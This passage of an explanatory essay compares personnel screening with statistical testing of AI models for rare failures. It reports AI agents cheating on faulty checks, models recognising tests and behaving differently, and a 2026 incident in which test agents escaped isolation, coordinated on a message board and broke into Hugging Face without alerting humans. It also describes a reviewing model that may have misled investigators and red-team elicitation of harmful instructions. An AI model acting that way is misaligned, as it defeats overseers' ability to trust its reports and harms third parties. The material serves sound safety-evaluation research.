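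The Army study shows that a plausible proxy can be badly misleading. The 5 percent of hospitalizations with the highest predicted risk accounted for 53 percent of suicides but only 9 percent of later suicide attempts. The model would have looked barely better than chance if it had been tested only on attempts. This is partly because Kessler and colleagues built it to predict suicides. But attempted suicide is much closer to suicide than arguing with a supervisor is to sabotage, so there is less reason to trust the proxies used for insiders.

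Pooling data from several agencies, countries or decades gives researchers more failures to study, but it also mixes different screens, workforces and definitions of failure. In the 2025 review of suicide models, the interval for sensitivity ran from 35 to 55 percent even with 35 million records, partly because results varied so much between studies. For espionage, the two known cases a year already come from the entire cleared workforce of the United States, so there is little more data to pool.

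An employer could admit some of the people who fail its screen, as the Navy did with 134 recruits, and see how they do. This is the most direct way to reduce range restriction, especially if the employer chooses them at random. It works for common failures such as early discharge. But if one rejected applicant in 1,000 would commit sabotage, the employer would have to admit 3,000 of them to expect three cases, and no nuclear program would agree to that. An agency could give them less sensitive posts instead, but people without access to weapons or secrets have little opportunity to fail in the ways the screen is meant to predict.

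An agency can avoid the danger by using simulated insiders. It can ask trusted employees to copy files or carry a forbidden item past a guard, and count how often its security system detects them. The CERT program at Carnegie Mellon also distributes artificial computer logs that include the activity of invented malicious employees. Such tests can supply hundreds of trials. If a system detects all of 300 staged thefts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 percent on its miss rate for thefts of that kind. But the people staging the thefts follow someone else's idea of how a thief behaves. They have no grievance, have little to fear and have not spent months planning, so they can test a monitoring system but not a screen meant to identify future thieves by their character.

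IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, took up the measurement problem in the mid-2010s with its program Scientific advances to Continuous Insider Threat Evaluation (SCITE). Part of the program looked for "active indicators", which are cues introduced into an employee's working environment that a harmless person would ignore but a spy would react to. For example, a hint that security staff might notice certain file searches should make no difference to someone searching for work, but might cause a spy to stop. If this works, it lowers the false positive rate by creating new evidence, whereas most screens only reweigh existing evidence.

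The other part of SCITE asked researchers to forecast how well an existing or proposed detection system would perform. This meant modeling the whole organization, including its data, software and analysts, because even an accurate alarm is useless if the staff have no time to investigate it. Such a forecast makes assumptions explicit and can show which missing number matters most. Researchers can check it against events an organization can count, such as policy violations. For espionage, they still have to estimate how real spies behave, and the agency might wait decades for enough cases to test that estimate.

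## How much testing can rule out a rare AI failure, 1993 to 2026

Two papers from 1993 showed that the most critical software, like personnel screens, is hard to test because failures are so rare, even though engineers can run a program as often as they like. The same arithmetic now applies to AI models.

### Software that must almost never fail

For airliner systems, engineers most often quote a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defended it as reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If a system just met this requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft using it would still have about a 10 percent chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

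In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to check a similar requirement. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, but a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

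Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait with "reliability growth models." A program fails less often as programmers fix its bugs, and these models extrapolate that trend. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. Butler and Finelli calculated that if the trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to meet the one-in-a-billion requirement, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

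Littlewood and Strigini used Bayes' theorem to work out what engineers can conclude from a test without any failures. If an engineer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and a program runs for *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without one is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has an even chance of lasting 1,000 more. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it must first run for a billion without a failure. An engineer who already has good reason to trust the program can be more confident, but almost all of that confidence comes from those earlier reasons, not the test.

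Outside software, engineers can add a safety margin, since a beam that holds three times its normal load will almost certainly hold the normal one. But a program can handle one input correctly and fail on another that looks nearly the same. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events, so engineers often cannot identify any "load" to increase. Having separate teams write versions of the same program helps less than one might expect, because inputs that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the others. Repeated polygraph tests have a similar weakness.

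### What 3,000 clean runs permit

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same query can therefore produce a harmless answer thousands of times and then a harmful one.

Suppose a developer runs a model on 3,000 tasks drawn at random from real use and sees no catastrophic failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. If people use the model a million times a day, that rate would mean 1,000 failures a day.

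| Clean test runs | 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate | Failures permitted at a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 a day |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 a day |
| 1.1 billion | 1 in 365 million | 1 a year |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower or zero, but someone with no other evidence could not assume that. If we apply Littlewood and Strigini's formula to uses instead of hours, the model has an even chance of completing its next 3,000 uses without a failure, which would take about four minutes. Its chance of completing the first day without a failure is 0.3 percent.

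The table's figures also depend on each run being an independent draw from real use. A developer who collects ten answers to each of 300 queries has 3,000 runs but has tested only 300 situations.

### Forecasting from the worst test queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to learn more from each test than whether the model misbehaved that time. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They estimated each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the query makes the model produce a specified bad behavior on one try. Two queries may both draw a refusal when tried once, although one would produce the behavior once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion.

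The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every test query. If the behavior is one exact sentence, the model's own token probabilities give the answer directly. Otherwise, testers must collect many answers to each query and count the bad ones.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). The score rises with *p*, and it spreads out very small probabilities so that they are easier to compare.
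3. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each one against the logarithm of the share of test queries that scored at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in *n* would reach, where *n* is the number of queries expected in use, and convert that score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the share of values above a high threshold shrinks in a regular way as the threshold rises, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like.

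As an invented example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the worst has a probability of one in 10,000. The line below passes through only these two points to keep the calculation short.

| How rare the query is | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
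| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But according to the forecast, a set of 100,000 queries probably includes one that produces the bad behavior about once in 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of behavior. For misuse, they had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to obtain instructions for making it. For misaligned actions, they generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions for an AI assistant and measured how often each set led the model to choose the bad option in multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries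 to forecast results for samples up to 1,000 times larger.

The table gives the average errors for misuse, converted from a logarithmic scale. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| Quantity forecast | Error of the tail method | Error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
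| Chance of at least one bad output, from 1,000 test queries | 20-fold | 300-fold |

A minority of very bad forecasts account for much of the 50-fold average error. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low, and so falsely reassuring, in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method.

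Most of the misuse results concern the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. In 75 percent of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The test queries and the "deployment" queries always came from the same source, so none of these results show how accurate the forecasts would be if users behaved differently from testers.

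### When the forecast is too low

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, May 2026) shows mathematically where the errors in this forecast come from. It finds that fitting a line to the top ten scores usually gives a forecast that is somewhat too high, which is the safer direction. The dangerous exception occurs when a rare type of query causes far more failures than the rest but is missing from the test set, because the line then describes only the ordinary queries.

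They built such a case with a small language model told a password and instructed never to reveal it. Most prompts were ordinary attempts to extract the password, and a few were strings of text that a computer had optimized to break the model. In one illustration, the forecast implied that the worst prompt would have a 35 percent chance of extracting the password, but the actual chance was 93 percent.

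Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model further until its failures follow the straight line. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made leaks much rarer, though it does not reduce the number of test queries needed. However, the training data included the same kind of optimized attack, used against other passwords. The experiment therefore shows that developers can make a known type of rare failure more predictable, but it offers little help with a type they have never seen. Schwarzer and Niekum also analyzed a million real chatbot conversations and found that the shape of the tail varied greatly with what they measured, so a line that fits one kind of failure may not fit another.

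### Making failures common on purpose

Another approach is to make the model fail more often and then adjust the estimated failure rate to account for this. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed why testing a single answer per request is misleading. They put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer, but over 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74 percent of them.

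The method, called importance sampling, first makes an unsafe version of the model by finding a direction in its internal activity that separates harmful from harmless answers and pushing the model along it. It then collects answers from the unsafe version and weights each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. If 200 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and each was 2,000 times as likely from the unsafe version, the estimated rate for the original is 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. A thousand answers from the original model would probably have contained no harmful ones.

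Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. They checked their estimates against only 10,000 direct samples per request, so their estimates for much rarer outputs were not checked this way. The method also needs access to the model's internals and examples of the bad behavior. It can badly underestimate the rate of harm if the original model sometimes does harm in a way that the unsafe version rarely does, because most samples will miss that kind of harm.

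Pernice and Aranguri also used a less safe version of the model, which they blended with the original in varying proportions. They measured how often the blends complied with harmful requests and extended the trend to the unblended original. Identifying the requests that the original would eventually comply with took up to 30 times fewer runs this way than by direct sampling. The method depends on the trend staying straight, which they observed in one small model and cannot explain from theory.

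The largest reduction in testing comes from a method borrowed from physics. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, adapts a technique for simulating rare molecular events. The model tested wrote children's stories, and the failure was text that is very hard to read. The program cuts a finished story, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result by a rule that favors less readable text. After many rounds, it has collected extreme examples, including a story that repeats the syllable "ru" more than 50 times. It then corrects for the bias to estimate how often the model would write such stories without that rule.

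According to the conference-page summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 8 million generated texts were enough to study events with an estimated frequency of one in 100 trillion. Direct sampling would need more than 10 million times as many texts to expect one example, so nobody can check the estimate that way. Dorman and colleagues found that some figures for the rarest texts might change substantially with a longer run. The search also needs a score that rises gradually as the text gets closer to failure. Readability can be scored this way, but whether an AI agent deletes a company's database is a yes-or-no outcome.

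In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested such methods on events whose probabilities they had established independently. The physics technique produced no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. Their own method retrains the model to fail more often, while penalizing it for drifting too far from the original, and then applies the same kind of weights that Angell and colleagues used. They guide the search by rewarding a step toward the failure, such as issuing a delete command, so they don't need to see a complete failure first. For events between one in 10 million and one in a billion, their method needed on average 800 times less computing than direct sampling. On one small model, 95 percent of estimates for such events typically fell within a factor of 16 of the true value. The tests covered simple events in small models,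 such as the appearance of particular tokens. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from the observed weights whether the search has missed another route to the failure.

All of these methods except that of Jones and colleagues estimate risk mainly for queries the tester has already chosen. Angell and colleagues showed how much the choice matters by having another AI model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. The original wording of one request had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, while its worst rewording had a 19 percent chance.

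### Three shared assumptions

A developer who uses any of these forecasts to judge a released model has to assume that the test inputs resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes the most direct attempt to ensure that they do. The new model writes the next reply to the openings of past conversations, with users' identities removed, and its replies are checked for misbehavior. The developer can then publish an expected rate before release and compare it with the rate observed afterwards. Few personnel screens have been checked this way. But past conversations cannot contain uses that people have not yet thought of, and a model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested.

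Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, would give extremely long answers to artificial prompts. Their method repeatedly keeps the prompts that produce the longest answers and tries variations on them, and it needed as few as 200 evaluations. The estimates changed substantially when they generated the prompts differently, so they present the figures as a way to compare models and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

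The tester must also recognize the bad behavior. Because there are thousands of answers to check, the judge is usually another AI model. When failures are very rare, most of the judge's alarms will probably be false, as with the polygraph. People can review the alarms, but nobody reviews the failures the judge misses.

The last assumption is that the tail continues smoothly, so the worst cases in the test are milder versions of the worst cases in use. Importance sampling similarly requires the unsafe version to fail in much the same ways as the original.

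A failure with one unforeseen trigger can violate all three assumptions. For example, an AI agent might pay invoices correctly except when an invoice combines a rare currency with a negative total, and then always send the money to the wrong account. If one invoice in 100,000 is like this, a company that processes a million a day will make about ten wrong payments daily. A test on 3,000 random invoices has a 97 percent chance of containing none of them, so the test does not resemble use in the one respect that matters. If the test does include one, a judge looking for signs of fraud may see an ordinary transfer. The elicitation probability is also close to one for these invoices and close to zero for all others, so a line fitted to the others would not predict the jump.

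A random test of 300,000 invoices would probably include the trigger, and a careful judge might then notice the error. A trigger that appears once in a billion uses would require a test 10,000 times larger. A developer who suspected the combination could find the fault with a single invoice, but this kind of targeted test isn't possible for a trigger nobody has foreseen.

### What a tester can do that an employer cannot

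A tester can restore a model to exactly the same state before each run, and can therefore measure an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 by running it enough times. An employee's chance of betraying secrets in a given situation can't be measured, because a decision such as Robert Hanssen's in 1979 to sell secrets can't be repeated from the same starting point.

Testers can also study models they would never release, for example by giving a deliberately unsafe model access to a simulated bank or laboratory and watching what it does. This avoids the range restriction that employers face, though the simulation has to be realistic.

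The other major advantage of testing AI models is that testers can search deliberately for failures. They can have one model continuously write attacks on another, whereas an investigator cannot try thousands of temptations on each applicant. A search that finds a failure proves that the failure is possible, which a random sample of any practical size might never do. It doesn't show how often the failure would happen in use, because the searcher chose the inputs for their effect. Jones and colleagues note that a search can turn up failures too rare to matter, and can miss important ones if testers look in the wrong place. A developer therefore needs random samples to estimate rates and searches to find faults, and still needs both when one of them finds no failures.

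Once testers find a fault, the developer can try to correct it in every copy of the model, which no employer can do with a workforce. But the copies share whatever faults remain, so the same trigger can make all of them fail at once. The correction may also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to be confident that it hadn't, except by running the repaired program for a long time without a failure. A developer who retrains a model after 3 million clean runs can't simply count those runs as evidence about the new version.

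## AI systems that behave differently outside the test, 2024 to 2026

Clean test runs limit a model's failure rate only if the model behaves in real use as it did in the test. If it doesn't, more runs may not help. Suppose a model recognizes a share *d* of its tests and never misbehaves in those, but fails at a rate *q* whenever it sees no sign of a test. Its failure rate in testing is then (1 − *d*)*q*. After *n* clean runs, the rule of three limits that rate to about 3/*n*, so the limit on *q* is:

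*q* ≤ 3 / [*n*(1 − *d*)]

If the model recognizes none of its tests, 3,000 clean runs rule out any *q* above one in 1,000. If it recognizes 99 percent of them, the same runs rule out only rates above one in 10, and the developer needs 300,000 clean runs to rule out rates above one in 1,000. If it recognizes every test, no number of runs sets a limit. Clean runs can't reveal *d* either, because a safe model and one that recognizes every test produce the same results.

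### How well models recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that someone is testing it. In 2024 the evidence was anecdotal. During a retrieval task, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus speculated that someone had planted a passage as a joke or to check its attention. According to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues in *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025. Needham's team asked nine models whether each of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from a test or from real use. They scored the models on the accuracy index that the National Research Council used for the polygraph, where guessing scores 0.5. The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with software tools.

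Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They chose up to five questions for each model, because a question that works well on one may work badly on another. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. These scores may partly reflect differences in subject, since many of the test transcripts were short questions and answers, while the real ones included more coding sessions.

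A model that tells tests from real use with an index of 0.89 would make many mistakes, but it could still exploit that ability by being cautious. Suppose it misbehaved only when a situation looked so real that just one test in 1,000 would look as real. Under the bell curves that the Council assumed for the polygraph, about 9 percent of real uses would look that real. The model would then misbehave almost 90 times as often in real use as in tests.

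These experiments measure whether models can recognize a test when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. Testers can look for signs that a model has considered it unprompted by checking its written reasoning for remarks about testing. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet often understood exactly what an alignment test was for. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. The table adds figures for OpenAI models that the news site Forkast attributes to Apollo Research, an outside tester.

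| Model | How often it showed awareness of a test |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Up to a third of runs in tests for scheming |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 percent early in training, 80 percent later |
| GPT-5.5, a trial version | 43 percent of samples |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 percent |
| GPT-6 Astra, at high reasoning effort | 41 percent |

The tests differed, so the table does not show a trend across companies. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI cautioned that the fall from 43 to 16 percent is not clearly good news. A model can recognize a test without writing that it has, so these percentages are lower limits.

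Experiments on models' internal activity provide the evidence that recognizing a test affects behavior. Li and colleagues cite three groups that found an internal signal related to evaluation awareness, strengthened or weakened it, and saw safety-relevant behavior change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and tells readers to consider that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

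### Making tests resemble real use

Even tests that have a new model write the next reply in a real conversation may contain traces of the older models that wrote the earlier replies, and the new model may detect them. Li and colleagues removed up to nine messages from the end of real coding conversations and had other models rewrite them. Readers still rated conversations begun by Claude models as more like real use than those begun by GPT or Gemini models.

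Testers can also weaken the model's internal signal that it is being tested, then run the same test again. If the model behaves worse, its earlier clean result depended partly on recognizing the test. If its behavior doesn't change, the earlier result is somewhat more credible, though the model may still have recognized the test.

### Where the comparison with job applicants fails

Job applicants also behave differently under assessment, but most of those who distort their answers on personality tests are ordinary candidates. Similarly, a model that recognizes a test is not necessarily dangerous, but its good behavior during the test, like an applicant's flattering answers, is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

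An applicant always knows that the questionnaire is a test, but a model has to infer that it is being tested. A developer can therefore try to hide the test, which an employer can do only by staging incidents at work. Test results can also overstate the danger from a model. Applicants rarely try to look worse than they are, but a model might, because it may assume that its actions in a simulation harm nobody, as Li and colleagues point out.

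Motive is another difference between applicants and models. An applicant who lies about drinking knows the truth and wants the job, whereas a model may have learned in training to respond differently to text that looks like an exam, without any plan to deceive. Its answers alone can't show whether it is deceiving deliberately, although this matters a great deal for predicting what it will do in an unfamiliar situation.

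### Cheating among teammates

A model that never suspects a test may still act differently in use because its circumstances differ. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the automatic checks was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. Each agent also had instructions not to cheat on the checks and to report a task it could not complete.

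When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code and whether it was accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

The teammate's example explains only part of the rise from 7 to 94 percent. The team instructions also stated that code would be accepted if it passed the visible checks. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, or 44 percent. In a later experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, going from none to one raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent.

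Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of the agents that saw one in the record still cheated. Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission, but they can also learn from a teammate's code how to pass a check that honest work cannot pass. A warning from an honest agent in the team chat helped much more if it came before the system had accepted a cheat. With the same warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the teammate's cheat had no label, and 82 percent did when it was marked as accepted.

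Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and the effect was not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty check in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another group found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. Cheating also did not always persist. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated on the first problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

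Psychiatric casualties in the Second World War similarly depended on a soldier's unit. In both cases, someone who examines individuals one at a time will miss a cause that appears only in groups. This is an analogy, since Vaid relies on research into human conformity, and a soldier who breaks down is not copying a forbidden shortcut. Vaid's evidence about causes is also better than the Army's, because an experimenter can show the same model two records that differ in one word, while no army could repeat a battle with the same soldier under a different sergeant.

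### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents influenced one another on a much larger scale while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, with tens of thousands of agents at once. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research.

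The agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI would score the test. They had already got the correct answers by cheating, but they expected a grader to check how they got them. OpenAI had no such check, so they could have received full marks without attacking anyone. The agents recognized that they were being tested, and their reasoning about the grader led them to behave worse, whereas testers mostly worry that a model will behave better when it recognizes a test.

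When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90 percent of them soon joined in. Many recognized that the attack went beyond their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some agents refused to take part.

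Earlier tests had covered parts of this behavior. OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the Sol version could find software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself, and that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5. But Sol supplied only about 5 percent of the agents in July, and the rest were copies of an unreleased research model. A test of one agent is also weak evidence of what 700 agents can do when they share discoveries. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, recalls in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the typical publicly known case six months earlier involved a single agent altering a test or reading an answer file. Cotra had expected to find only a few agents involved.

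In its technical report, OpenAI attributed the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for very long periods, and messages from other agents. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were more likely to join the board the longer they reasoned.

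The combination was less surprising than this account suggests. Agents in training had been leaving each other messages since May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this late that month. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not grasp its significance, and testing resumed two days later. As in the Nidal Hasan case, people in different parts of the organization had some of the evidence. But this comparison is made in hindsight, and it leaves out all the other odd behavior that OpenAI's staff saw and that led to nothing.

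In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when it added the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. The July test therefore overstated the risk to customers, although earlier tests had understated the risk from research models running inside the company.

OpenAI has since built a test based on this failure. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48 percent of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This is good evidence of improvement on a known kind of failure, but weaker evidence about kinds not yet seen, because OpenAI designed the test after seeing the failure. Forkast reported that Astra also showed awareness of being tested in 41 percent of Apollo's samples at high reasoning effort, so its result may not carry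 over fully to real use.

### One flaw in every copy

The known rate of espionage is an average over people who differ in character, debts and loyalties. A released model may run as thousands of copies with the same internal values, so a flaw in one is present in all of them. The table uses hypothetical numbers to compare 1,000 employees, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of failing in some crisis, with 1,000 copies of a model that has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a flaw that the crisis would trigger.

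| | 1,000 employees | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none fails | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that all fail | Practically zero | 0.1% |

The failure rate per person and the failure rate per copy can thus be equal while the risks are very different. An organization can usually survive one disloyal employee, but it may not survive the failure of every system it relies on in the same hour. A clean record also means less for the copies, because testing 3,000 copies is more like interviewing one employee 3,000 times than vetting 3,000 employees. The copies would probably have a clean record whether or not their average failure rate was acceptable, whereas 1,000 employees would more often than not include at least one failure.

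In practice, copies of an AI system do not behave identically, because they receive different tasks and choose their words partly at random. In July most agents never reached the message board, and a few of those that reached it refused to help. The agents' failures were correlated but not simultaneous, and the messages they sent one another caused part of the correlation.

Shared flaws also undermine checks that depend on a second opinion. Two people guarding a nuclear weapon protect it because both are unlikely to be disloyal at once, but a second copy of a model may have the same fault as the first. METR faced this problem in its investigation because the transcripts were so long that it had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although Sol agents had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately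 misled the investigators.

### Evidence beyond behavior

Investigators of the July incident could read the agents' written reasoning, a kind of record that no inquiry into a human attacker has had. METR found that 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour had expressed an interest in the scoring system. An AI sorted the agents, and METR had no time to check its work in detail. Such records can mislead because a model's written reasoning may leave out the real cause of what it does. About 7 percent of the transcripts also contained actions or results that agents had falsified in small trials.

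OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved its monitors by studying this incident, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would detect a different kind of failure. Their usefulness also depends on how many false alarms the staff must investigate.

Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes as it works, beyond its written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes, which are simple statistical classifiers, that separated test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an accuracy index above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that such signals grew steadily with model size across 15 models. Vaid trained a probe on a small model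 to detect that the model had permission to cheat. The scale ran from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission. Agents that saw a cheat labeled as accepted averaged 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without a label averaged 0.35, though the margins of error overlap.

Probes can reveal a difference between two models that behave the same way, which no number of clean runs can do. But an index of 0.7 is low for detecting something rare, and a probe for dangerous intentions would raise many false alarms for each correct alarm, as the polygraph does with spies. The probe would also need training examples, and developers have few or none for a failure they have never seen.

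Outside assessors can add evidence from a company's own records. In June 2026, before the attack, METR (2026) warned that ordinary pre-release tests cannot establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to internal systems. For METR's August investigation, OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Like a review of known spies, such a sample leaves out most of those who did nothing. The investigators substantially revised their report after OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone.

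METR spent six days at OpenAI and could not question the research model that had led the attack. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR said the report noted any omission important to its conclusions. The agreed scope excluded how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to examine how the behavior arose in training and whether the agents would do worse, and accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.
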